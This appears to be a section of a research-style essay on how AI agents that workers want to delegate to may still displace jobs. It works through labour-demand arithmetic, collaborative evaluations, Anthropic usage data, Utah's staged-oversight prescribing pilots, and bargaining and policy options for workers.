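Both findings can be true, because the experiment measured how much people with jobs got done, while the payroll data show how many people had jobs. Solving 15% more problems an hour means each problem takes 13% less time. When customer support becomes cheaper for the company to run, people don't contact it more often, so ε may be close to zero. By the formula, the company then needs about 13% fewer workers to deal with the same problems, so an assistant can reduce hiring even if it never replaces anyone in a conversation.

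It is harder to explain why the losses fall on the young. If an assistant gives beginners some of the skill of experienced workers, a company should want more beginners, who are cheaper. Autor and Thompson's model also predicts this when a job comes to need less expertise. Perhaps companies find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. Or newer systems may answer the easy questions themselves and leave angry customers and complicated problems to experienced workers.

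In that case, the help for beginners could have been temporary. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, model workers who can either do a task themselves or delegate it to a machine. In many of the cases they study, inequality between workers first falls as the machine improves and then rises again. An assistant that can write a decent reply mainly helps people who couldn't write one themselves. Once it can handle a whole routine complaint, it may be most helpful to people who are good at the rest of the job. An experiment with an early version would find that beginners gain most, and a company that relied on that result to plan its hiring five years later could be badly wrong.

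## Weighing the wish to delegate against the risk of displacement

Workers can be glad to hand over a task even though some of them will lose their jobs as a result. Anyone who decides which agents to build, buy or fund therefore needs to know both what workers want to delegate and which jobs that would put at risk, and how to choose when the two conflict.

Developers, employers and research funders control different things. A developer chooses which tasks an agent does and how it works with people, but has little say over how customers use the time it saves. An employer decides how to use that time and can find out how its own staff spend the week. A funder, such as a government research agency, can compare whole occupations and attach conditions to its money. For example, it could require firms to agree not to lay anyone off during a project that tests a new agent.

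### What to measure

Six things about a task matter most:

- **Delegation desire and its spread.** Even an average of 4.2 can include people who don't want the agent at all.
- **Current agent capability.** Ratings of capability go out of date quickly. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI from workers, covering over 3,000 text-based tasks from their jobs. Performance was improving rapidly across a wide range of tasks, so WORKBank's expert ratings from early 2025 are probably too low by now.
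- **Share of working time.** A task that comes up every day might take five minutes or five hours.
- **Expertise.** In the survey ratings that Li and colleagues used for JobBench, web administrators gave 3.80 to watching for intrusions and reporting security breaches. If that is one of the hardest parts of the job, delegating it could lower their pay even if nobody is laid off.
- **Elasticity of demand.** This is useful only alongside the share of the price that pays for these workers' time.
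- **Who controls the time saved.** Managers may cut jobs, workers may rest, or a union may have negotiated a shorter week.

JobBench already combines the wish to delegate with total wages. Li and colleagues used total wages to measure economic importance, but an occupation's wages are also the most its workers could lose. A high total therefore moves an occupation up their list, though it would be a reason for caution in a measure of displacement.

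They also assume that automating what workers want to delegate raises both satisfaction and productivity. That may be true for people who keep their jobs, but data entry keyers, one of the 35 occupations, might have little left to do if an agent took over data entry.

### Two equally popular tasks

Imagine that accounts clerks spend 60% of their time entering invoices, and physicians spend 15% of theirs writing up visits. Both groups rate their task 4.2 out of 5 for delegation, and an agent can do either task completely. These numbers are invented. By the formula for labour demand, the amount of human work changes by the factor (1 − s)^(1 − ε), where s is the share of time the agent takes over and ε is the elasticity of demand. If ε is 0.5, this gives

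clerks: 0.40^0.5 ≈ 0.63, a fall of 37%

physicians: 0.85^0.5 ≈ 0.92, a fall of 8%

The table adds the result for a higher elasticity.

| | Clerks entering invoices | Physicians writing up visits |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation desire | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Share of working time | 60% | 15% |
| Labour needed if ε = 0.5 | −37% | −8% |
| Labour needed if ε = 1.5 | +58% | +8% |

A survey of what workers want to delegate would rank the tasks equally. But delegating the clerks' task poses a far greater threat to jobs at the lower elasticity and creates far more work at the higher one.

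The hopeful figure of 58% more clerks is hard to believe unless the clerks work for a firm that sells bookkeeping. At a furniture maker, their pay might be 5% of the price of a sofa. The agent would then make sofas only 3% cheaper, and even with ε at 1.5 the firm would need 58% fewer clerks. If physicians' pay is a fifth of the price of a visit, visits also become 3% cheaper, and the clinic needs 11% fewer physicians. It might still keep them all if patients are waiting for appointments.

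The risk of displacement also changes as agents improve. If the agent could handle only half the invoice work, s would be 0.3, and with ε at 0.5 the need for clerks would fall by 16%. A better agent could increase that drop to 37% without any change in what the clerks want.

### Why one combined score misleads

A planner might want to reduce all this to one number, such as

score = desire − k × (percentage fall in labour)

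With ε at 0.5 and k at 0.02, the clerks' task scores about 3.5 and the physicians' about 4.0. With k at 0.05, they score about 2.4 and 3.8. If the planner builds agents for tasks that score above 3, the clerks get one at the lower k but not at the higher. The data don't determine which k is right.

The score also counts some of the risk twice. Shao and colleagues found that the desire to delegate is lower where workers worry more about their jobs (a rank correlation of −0.22) or enjoy the task more (−0.28). A clerk who fears layoffs may already have given a lower rating, and subtracting the risk lowers it again. A bonus for removing tedious work would similarly count enjoyment twice.

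Based on the squared correlations, the ranking of tasks by desire to delegate shares only about 5% of its variation with the ranking by worry and 8% with the ranking by enjoyment. But a fixed correction wouldn't remove the overlap, because it differs from person to person. One clerk may have foreseen layoffs while another has never thought about them, and neither clerk's rating is likely to account for people the firm no longer hires. It would be better to ask workers about desire twice, with and without a guarantee of the same job and pay. Planners could then use the answers given with the guarantee and estimate the displacement risk separately.

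The choice of k is also a moral choice between the people who gain and the people who lose. Suppose an agent takes over the invoices of 100 clerks, and 37 of them lose their jobs. Each is out of work for six months and loses $2,000 a month after benefits, so together they lose $444,000. The 63 who remain would each pay $100 a month to be rid of the invoices, or $6,300 in total. At that rate, their gain takes almost six years to equal what the others lost.

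The employer saves 37 salaries of $3,500 a month, or $129,500 a month before the cost of the agent. That is enough to cover the clerks' losses in less than four months. Under the Kaldor-Hicks standard, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. This change probably qualifies, but the standard doesn't require anyone to pay the compensation. A clerk who receives nothing has good reason to reject a score that counts former colleagues' relief as making up for the lost job.

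### Alternatives to a single score

Separate thresholds prevent a strong wish from outweighing a large loss. A funder might support an agent only if desire averages at least 3.5 and labour would fall by no more than 10% with ε at 0.5. The physicians' task passes because the estimated fall is 8%, while the clerks' task exceeds the limit and fails however much they want the agent. But small differences near the limit matter too much, since the physicians' task would fail if the estimate were 11%. When a task fails, funders could negotiate conditions, such as retraining or a promise to reduce staff only by not replacing people who leave.

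A two-way chart keeps more information. One axis shows desire, the other shows the change in labour, and each task appears as a box covering the plausible range of both. With eight ratings, an average desire of 4.2 is consistent with a true average from about 3.4 to 5. If ε lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the physicians' box runs from −8% to +8% on the labour axis and the clerks' from −37% to +58%, or lower still if the clerks' pay is a small part of the price. The four-zone chart of desire and capability would put both tasks in the same place. The range of labour changes for the clerks is so wide that a study of demand for their work would be more useful than another survey of their wishes.

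Priority rules give extra weight to people who are most at risk or worst off. If the funder counts each dollar a displaced clerk loses as three, the relief of the other clerks takes almost 18 years to make up for the loss. The weight of three is still a moral judgment, but people can see it and argue about it.

Developers who follow a rule like this might build agents for well-paid physicians and leave clerks with the tedious work, because clerks are at greater risk of displacement. Giving extra weight to the clerks' relief as well as their losses would partly correct this. It may be better still to build the clerks' agent and make the employer share the savings with anyone it displaces, but a developer can't do that alone.

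For most decisions, the chart and a limit on acceptable losses seem better than a score. The chart takes longer to read, but it doesn't hide how little anyone knows about demand.

### Whose wishes count

WORKBank covers only people who already do a task, but trainees, job-seekers and clients also have a stake in it.

Trainees may need to practise a task that experienced colleagues are tired of. Job-seekers can't judge a task they have never done, but they can compare jobs. The Swiss adolescents who chose between training programmes could weigh both AI use and the risk of replacement.

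Clients may object to an agent that workers want. Wheeler and colleagues found that US adults were more willing to delegate communication and travel to AI than matters of physical or mental health. They were also less willing to delegate an activity if they thought automation would make it less fulfilling, while privacy concerns made no clear difference after controlling for other factors. The respondents were considering AI for their own tasks, so the survey is only weak evidence of how patients would feel about an agent that writes up their visits.

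It makes sense to ask each group about what it knows and has to live with. Physicians can describe the work, trainees can explain what they still need to learn, and patients can say which errors they would accept and who may see their records. Averaging everyone's ratings would be a mistake because a clinic has a few physicians and thousands of patients, so the patients' mild preferences could outweigh the physicians' strong ones.

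Job-seekers are the hardest to include, because nobody knows which of them the clinic would have hired. Unions could represent them, but most union members already have jobs, so a training college that depends on its students finding work might do it better.

### A field trial

An experiment could test whether agents chosen by workers turn out better than agents chosen by managers. It might work like this:

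1. Researchers recruit several hundred teams that do similar office work. In every team, the workers and the manager separately choose agents from the same menu, with the same budget.
2. The researchers randomly give each team the workers' choices, the manager's choices or no new agent.
3. They follow everyone for at least a year, including people who leave.

Workers and managers should all choose before the random draw, so that the researchers can compare what happens to the same tasks with and without an agent. The researchers would also learn how often the two groups disagree. If their lists are nearly identical, it matters little who chooses, and the researchers can concentrate on what employers do with the saved time.

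Payroll records would provide data on hours, pay and hiring, which the researchers should break down by age and experience. The researchers could also measure output together with errors, test workers' skills without the agent before and after they start using it, and ask them at random moments how their work feels.

The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, each group needs roughly

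n ≈ 16 × (σ / d)²

teams, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome between teams. Suppose yearly changes in team size have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 5 points. Each group then needs 16 × 3² = 144 teams, or 432 in all. With ten people per team, that is more than 4,000 workers, so several employers would probably have to take part.

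Even a trial of this size would miss effects on competing firms, which might lose customers and staff to the firms taking part. Randomising whole regions would capture some of these effects but cost much more. Teams within one firm can also affect each other, for example if managers respond to the time saved in one team by freezing recruitment in all of them.

Managers might also postpone layoffs until the study ends, and a year is too short to find out whether trainees who never did the routine work become competent senior staff.

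### Scoring people and AI together

Developers release new models too often to wait a year for each result, so they also need faster tests. Most benchmarks test AI alone, but Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. They expect these evaluations to steer developers towards systems that help people instead of replacing them.

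In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a web page about the project, the team's performance is

Y = f(K, L)

where K is the computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. Researchers would report how well the person does alone, how well the AI does alone, how well they do together, and how much an extra minute of human time adds.

The risk of displacement depends on how well the person and the agent each perform alone and how well they perform together. Suppose a person scores 60 alone, an agent scores 90 alone, and together they score 91. The agent improves the person's score by 31 points, but the person improves the agent's by only one. A developer could truthfully advertise the agent as a great help to workers, and an employer could dismiss those workers on the basis of the same results.

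*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

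People gained most from AI where it was already better than they were, which is also where an employer has the least reason to keep them. Combinations of people and AI did better when the two divided the work, though this is only a correlation. The results varied widely, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the review.

Other tests have found that people add a lot to an agent's work. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), 99 people worked with an agent on travel plans, data analysis or a review of related research. The person and the agent could both edit a shared workspace and send messages at any time. Users preferred the joint result to an agent's solo work in 86% of cases for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for the reviews.

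People helped most with travel, where they know their own tastes. They may also have favoured work they had helped to produce. Satisfaction with the collaboration was lowest for the research reviews (3.06 out of 5), where users had strong views and often had to give step-by-step instructions. Communication broke down in some way in 65% of sessions. The agent ran on a 2024 model, so agents on newer models may communicate better and need less help.

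*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 programmers on tasks meant to require both a person and an AI. AI alone solved 0.67%, people alone solved 18.89%, and together they solved 31.11%. AI scored low partly because the researchers kept only types of task on which every leading model they tried succeeded at most 10% of the time. The experiment shows that such tasks exist, but not how much of a programmer's job they make up.

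The agent that works best alone may be a poor assistant. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) had models either do seven work tasks themselves or write advice for a weaker model. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the task best was not the best adviser, and on three of the seven, the weaker model did best without any advice. An employer who picks an assistant from a ranking of autonomous agents could therefore choose badly, although people may use advice differently than the weaker model did.

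Agents' performance also depends on the kind of teamwork. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that tasks based on accident reports were easiest for agents, while negotiations and team decisions were hardest. The leading models did better than the average model on every kind of task except negotiation.

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) want tests to cover learning, mental effort and people's sense of control as well as output. They suggest starting with a study of programmers fixing real software problems. It would compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI either in real time or by passing work back and forth. Participants would also take a test without AI before and after the study, which could show whether a tool raises output while weakening skills.

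Studies with people are slow and expensive, and their results vary with how good the participants are at using AI. Simulated people could help with early screening, but they probably don't get tired or make mistakes the way real workers do.

Even these broader tests leave out pay, hiring and who controls the saved time. The researchers set the number of participants, so nobody loses a job when a team gets faster. The clerks and their invoice agent would get the same high score whether the employer later kept 100 clerks or 63. The tests can also give a high score to an agent for a task that workers would rather keep.

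## Whether agents built to assist will go on assisting

Even if a developer sets out to build an assistant and finds in testing that people work much better with it, the test covers only one version of the agent. A later version may do the work just as well without the person.

Taxi driving may be an example of a job that technology first opens to more people and then automates. Phone apps let millions of people become drivers, but driverless taxis are now spreading through American cities, which Acemoglu and colleagues think "could mean the end of the road" for those drivers. Barnett and colleagues, who want AI to do all human work, expect almost every job to be automated.

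An agent can go from assisting with a task to automating it without eliminating the worker's job. A credit analyst might start with an agent that checks financial ratios. A later version might calculate all the ratios itself and help the analyst judge risk. The analyst can keep both the job and the assistant only while there is work that the agent can't do, that the bank or its customers want a person to do, or that the law requires a person to do.

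### When agents can do the tasks people want to keep

In early 2025, 31.6% of the tasks in WORKBank were in the Red Light Zone, meaning agents could do them but workers didn't want to delegate them. Another 12.6% were Low Priority tasks, which workers didn't want to delegate and agents couldn't do. If agents learn to do those too, the Red Light Zone grows from about 267 of the 844 tasks to 373, or 44.2%.

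Nobody had decided to leave the extra 106 tasks to people. A ticket agent who likes tracing lost baggage kept that task partly because software was bad at it. Once software is good at it, the ticket agent keeps the task only if the airline chooses to allow it or a contract or law requires it.

Better agents can also do more of the tasks that workers want to delegate. Another 12.7% of tasks were ones that workers wanted to delegate but agents couldn't yet do, so by this count progress helps workers about as often as it threatens them. This comparison holds only if workers' wishes stay the same, and they may not. Someone who distrusted an agent in 2025 might happily use one that has since done the task well many times.

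### How much programmers still do

Programming has probably changed the most. Anthropic said in a securities filing that its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI also wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

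These figures are compatible because they measure different things. If an engineer describes a feature, rejects the agent's first attempt and approves the second, AI has written every line, which would count towards Anthropic's 90%, but a person has steered the change, which would count towards DeepMind's 88%. AI now writes most of the code at both companies, while people still do much of the work of deciding what to write and whether it is good enough. Neither figure measures how much effort that steering takes, which could be an hour of discussion or a single correction.

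Human attention is becoming scarce, though. As Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report, agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked by August. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents produce. Employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. In a 40-hour week, that is 8.8 hours of attention for 240 hours of agents' work:

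8.8 × 60 / 240 = 2.2 minutes for each hour an agent works

The average is rough because the two figures come from different measurements, but it suggests how a partnership could fade without anyone deciding to end it. As people take on more agents, they have less attention for each one, and they start to check only samples of the work or let another agent check it.

The entry-level share of Anthropic's technical hires has also fallen since March 2025, from nearly 30% to 9%, which the company attributes to AI. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's experience may also be unusual, because few other companies build the agents they use or have so many staff who know how to direct them.

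### Whether people are delegating more

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, is the longest-running public record of automating and augmenting use. Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations into five types. The first two count as automation and the other three as augmentation:

- **Directive:** the person hands over a task and Claude completes it with little discussion.
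- **Feedback loop:** the person asks for something and then for changes, such as an edited email and then a more casual version.
- **Task iteration:** the person and Claude work on the task together.
- **Validation:** the person asks for feedback on their own work.
- **Learning:** the person asks for an explanation.

Feedback loops are hard to distinguish from task iteration. A conversation in which someone asks for six changes to an email could count as either, and Claude itself classifies the conversations.

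On Claude's chat website, the balance has gone back and forth, as these figures from Anthropic (2026) show.

| Month | Augmenting | Automating |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

By February 2026 the augmenting share was 53%, according to PPC Land. Anthropic concluded from the figures up to November that the underlying trend was still towards automation, because the automating share was 4 points higher than in January. That is weak evidence of a trend, because the share had moved by as much in the previous three months.

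However, the chat figures could also hide a real shift toward automation, because people have been moving coding work to products that automate more of it. Suppose 45 of 100 chat conversations are automating, and 15 of those move to a coding agent. The augmenting share of the remaining chats rises from 55% to 65%, although nobody is collaborating more. Automation was much more common among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, and in September 2025 Anthropic classified 77% of their use as automation. That share fell sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

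There is some evidence that people keep collaborating with AI as they gain experience, rather than delegating everything. People who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely to iterate and less likely to give a single instruction than newer users, the opposite of what Anthropic had expected. The longer-term users' conversations also succeeded more often, by about 4 percentage points after controlling for the task, the model and the country. Experience may not explain these differences, since early adopters could simply be different kinds of people.

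The design of the product seems to matter too. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the work on the same kinds of task. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of discussion in chat and one human prompt in Claude Code.

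Claude Code sessions use the most capable models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when the comparison was limited to the same class of model. Better models alone therefore don't explain why people delegate more in Claude Code. People who want to delegate may be more likely to choose it, but developers can probably also influence how much people stay involved.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

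In some professions the law keeps a person involved. Prescribing medicine, for example, normally requires a licence, which software can't hold. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, adjust a rule for one product for a limited, supervised period if the industry's regulator agrees.

Utah began with prescription renewals. The *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, presents a pilot with the company Doctronic as a way to delegate repetitive work and "lighten clinician workload". The AI could renew existing prescriptions but not issue new ones, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of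 about 10%.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The state answered the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). By October it had added three more pilots, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). One of them lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight:

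| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

In the first stage, the AI assists a physician, who makes the decision. By the last stage, it prescribes alone and the physician audits. The schedule depends on the number of patients, so the software can reach the last stage without improving.

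How much the early stages can reveal depends on how rare the mistakes are. Suppose the AI prescribes something unsuitable for one patient in 200. The chance that the first 100 patients include no such mistake is

0.995^100 ≈ 0.61

The AI would probably start prescribing without prior approval before any physician had seen it make a mistake. The chance of no mistake among the first 500 is only 8%, so the second stage is much more informative, if the reviewers recognise mistakes. This may be good enough for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The same schedule would be much riskier for a drug with dangerous interactions.

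Utah's approach has the advantage that officials decided openly when to loosen oversight, and the agreement is temporary. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, says his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time". Most office workers have no such protection. A bank, for example, usually needs nobody's permission to stop asking its analysts to approve an agent's risk reports.

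### The same tool in different hands

Even an agent that never improves can stop serving the worker if the employer uses it differently. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two systems that direct people's work. Empowerment Companion helps cleaners by turning work orders into prompts for each person, explaining how to remove a grease stain, and using a camera to check whether the job meets the contract. A start-up developed it with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. Amazon uses the other system, an app called Amazon Flex, to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers.

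Acemoglu and colleagues guess that Empowerment Companion and Amazon's Flex use similar technology and that the important difference is intention. Empowerment Companion is meant to give cleaners more autonomy, while Flex apparently gives Amazon more control. They can't predict whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion like Flex.

A camera record used to remind a cleaner about a missed corner could also help a manager decide whom to dismiss. Good intentions are weak protection against this. A contract could specify who may see the record and what they may do with it, and would still apply if the cleaning company were sold.

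The US patent office has a similarly ambiguous tool, which finds earlier inventions that resemble a new application. Examiners who used to spend up to a day searching can get results in seconds. The tool makes their judgment more valuable if they can use the saved time to compare inventions more carefully. But if the office gives them more applications instead, they do the same work faster. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call the tool pro-worker only tentatively.

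The employer usually buys the agent and makes these decisions. Johnson told MIT Sloan that replacing people is "the path of least resistance" and that the outcome depends on what leaders want from AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles.

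The companies got most of the benefits. Of the uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised output and 19% cut costs, while 7% directly benefited employees and only 1% gave them more rest, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the interviews. One executive found that staff were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend ten hours a week walking their dogs. Some managers used AI-generated reports on workload and errors to ask employees why they had slowed down.

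*The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing the approach as moving jobs towards tasks "that AI can't yet accomplish". That may keep people employed for now, but a better agent could take over those tasks too. The tasks left to people may also be worse. Anthropic's index suggests that if Claude did everything people already use it for in these jobs, a travel agent would lose the complicated planning and keep the ticket purchases and payments, while a property manager would lose the bookkeeping and keep the negotiations.

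Many workers expect employers to benefit most from AI. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports a survey of 1,533 US workers that Ipsos carried out in June. Groundwork, a progressive advocacy group, sponsored the survey. Of those surveyed, 51% thought AI at work would benefit only or mostly owners and executives, 6% thought most or all of the benefits would go to workers, and about one in seven thought nobody would benefit.

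People with more education were more hopeful about their own jobs. Of those with a college degree, 46% expected AI to help them and improve their job, compared with 19% of those with a high-school education. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, the people who delegated most were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. But programmers and managers made up about half of that sample, and people who dislike AI are unlikely to use Claude regularly. Both surveys measure expectations, which may turn out to be wrong.

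### Ways to give workers influence

Workers can sometimes bargain over how an employer uses AI. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with Hollywood studios, a screenwriter may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio can't require it. Studios must tell writers if any material the studio gives them came from AI, and they can't use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit. Later that year, actors won the right to consent to digital replicas and be paid for them. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in 2025 that kept a ban on fully automated terminals.

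The writers' agreement comes close to letting workers decide which tasks to delegate. Its effect on jobs is hard to measure because studios were also ordering fewer shows. Rules about how people write scripts cannot make studios order more. Bargaining works best for people who can stop production together, but only about one in ten US workers belongs to a union.

Consultation rights can cover workers whose unions are weaker. In Germany, elected works councils must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff, and since 2021 they have had a right to outside advice on AI. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviewed evidence on giving workers a formal say in how companies are run, and found zero or small positive effects on workers and firms. These findings suggest that consultation is not expensive for employers, but that it is also unlikely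 to transform jobs. Most of the evidence predates AI agents, which may give workers more to negotiate about.

Governments could also use their own spending to encourage AI that assists workers. US public insurance programmes paid for 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health spending in 2023, and public money pays for 92% of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest setting goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, and paying for care that nurse practitioners provide with its help. There is good evidence that public money can change what hospitals buy. After a 2009 law introduced payments for adopting electronic health records and penalties for not doing so, the share of hospitals with them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. But many physicians complain about the time they spend typing into these records, so a buyer who wants to help staff should consult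 them before choosing a system.

Taxes are a blunter tool. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the US tax code burdens employers much more for hiring people than for investing in software, and they would tax the two more equally. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) used an economic model to estimate that ideal tax rates would raise employment by about 4%. A software tax that separates assistants from replacements would be hard to design, because a bank may pay for the same subscription whether it keeps ten analysts or eight. Lower taxes on wages would avoid this problem, but the government would have to make up the revenue elsewhere.

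Workers might have more power if they controlled the expertise that employers record. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that few people would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them, but companies increasingly train AI on their employees' work. The researchers want laws that give workers more ownership of their know-how. Such a law could, for example, require a bank to pay its analysts for as long as an agent uses their corrections. But if 200 analysts had corrected the agent, the bank could easily do without any one of them, so the right to payment would be worth little unless they negotiated together. Acemoglu and colleagues offer no evidence yet of how such a law would work.

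All of these measures could protect people who already have jobs at the expense of everyone else. Ride-hailing hurt taxi drivers but helped passengers and a larger number of new drivers, and a strong drivers' union might have blocked it. The American Medical Association has for decades resisted letting nurse practitioners do more, and research on professional licensing generally finds that it raises prices and has at best mixed effects on quality. A medical board that objects to AI prescribing may be protecting patients, physicians' incomes or both, and outsiders can't easily tell which. For someone who can't afford a doctor's appointment, an acne service that starts at $4.99 a month could be an improvement.

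This is a good reason to be careful about letting workers veto an agent. It is a much weaker objection to giving workers a share of the savings, a promise of retraining or control over who sees their data, since customers can still get the cheaper service. Newcomers are harder to protect, because an employer can keep a promise not to lay anyone off and still stop hiring.

### How fast replacement could come

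Workers need time to negotiate any of this, and researchers disagree about how much they will have. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that how fast it has effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and its performance on open-ended ones.

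If they are right, programming is a poor guide to other work. A programmer can find out within seconds whether code works, but a credit analyst may wait three years to discover that a loan was a mistake, so a bank has more reason to keep a person involved. Even the hospitals that had public money to install electronic records took most of a decade to do so.

The speed also matters for pay. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages stay flat or rise if AI raises growth to no more than about twice the normal rate. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer in the scenarios where growth is faster than ever before. The slower-growth result is reassuring only if the model is right about how quickly the economy can create other work.

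Slow adoption by employers may not protect their workers for long, because new companies don't have old habits to change. In Anthropic's interviews, one start-up said it would need four times as many employees without AI. A bank might spend five years deciding how its analysts should work with agents and lose its customers to a new lender that uses agents instead of analysts.
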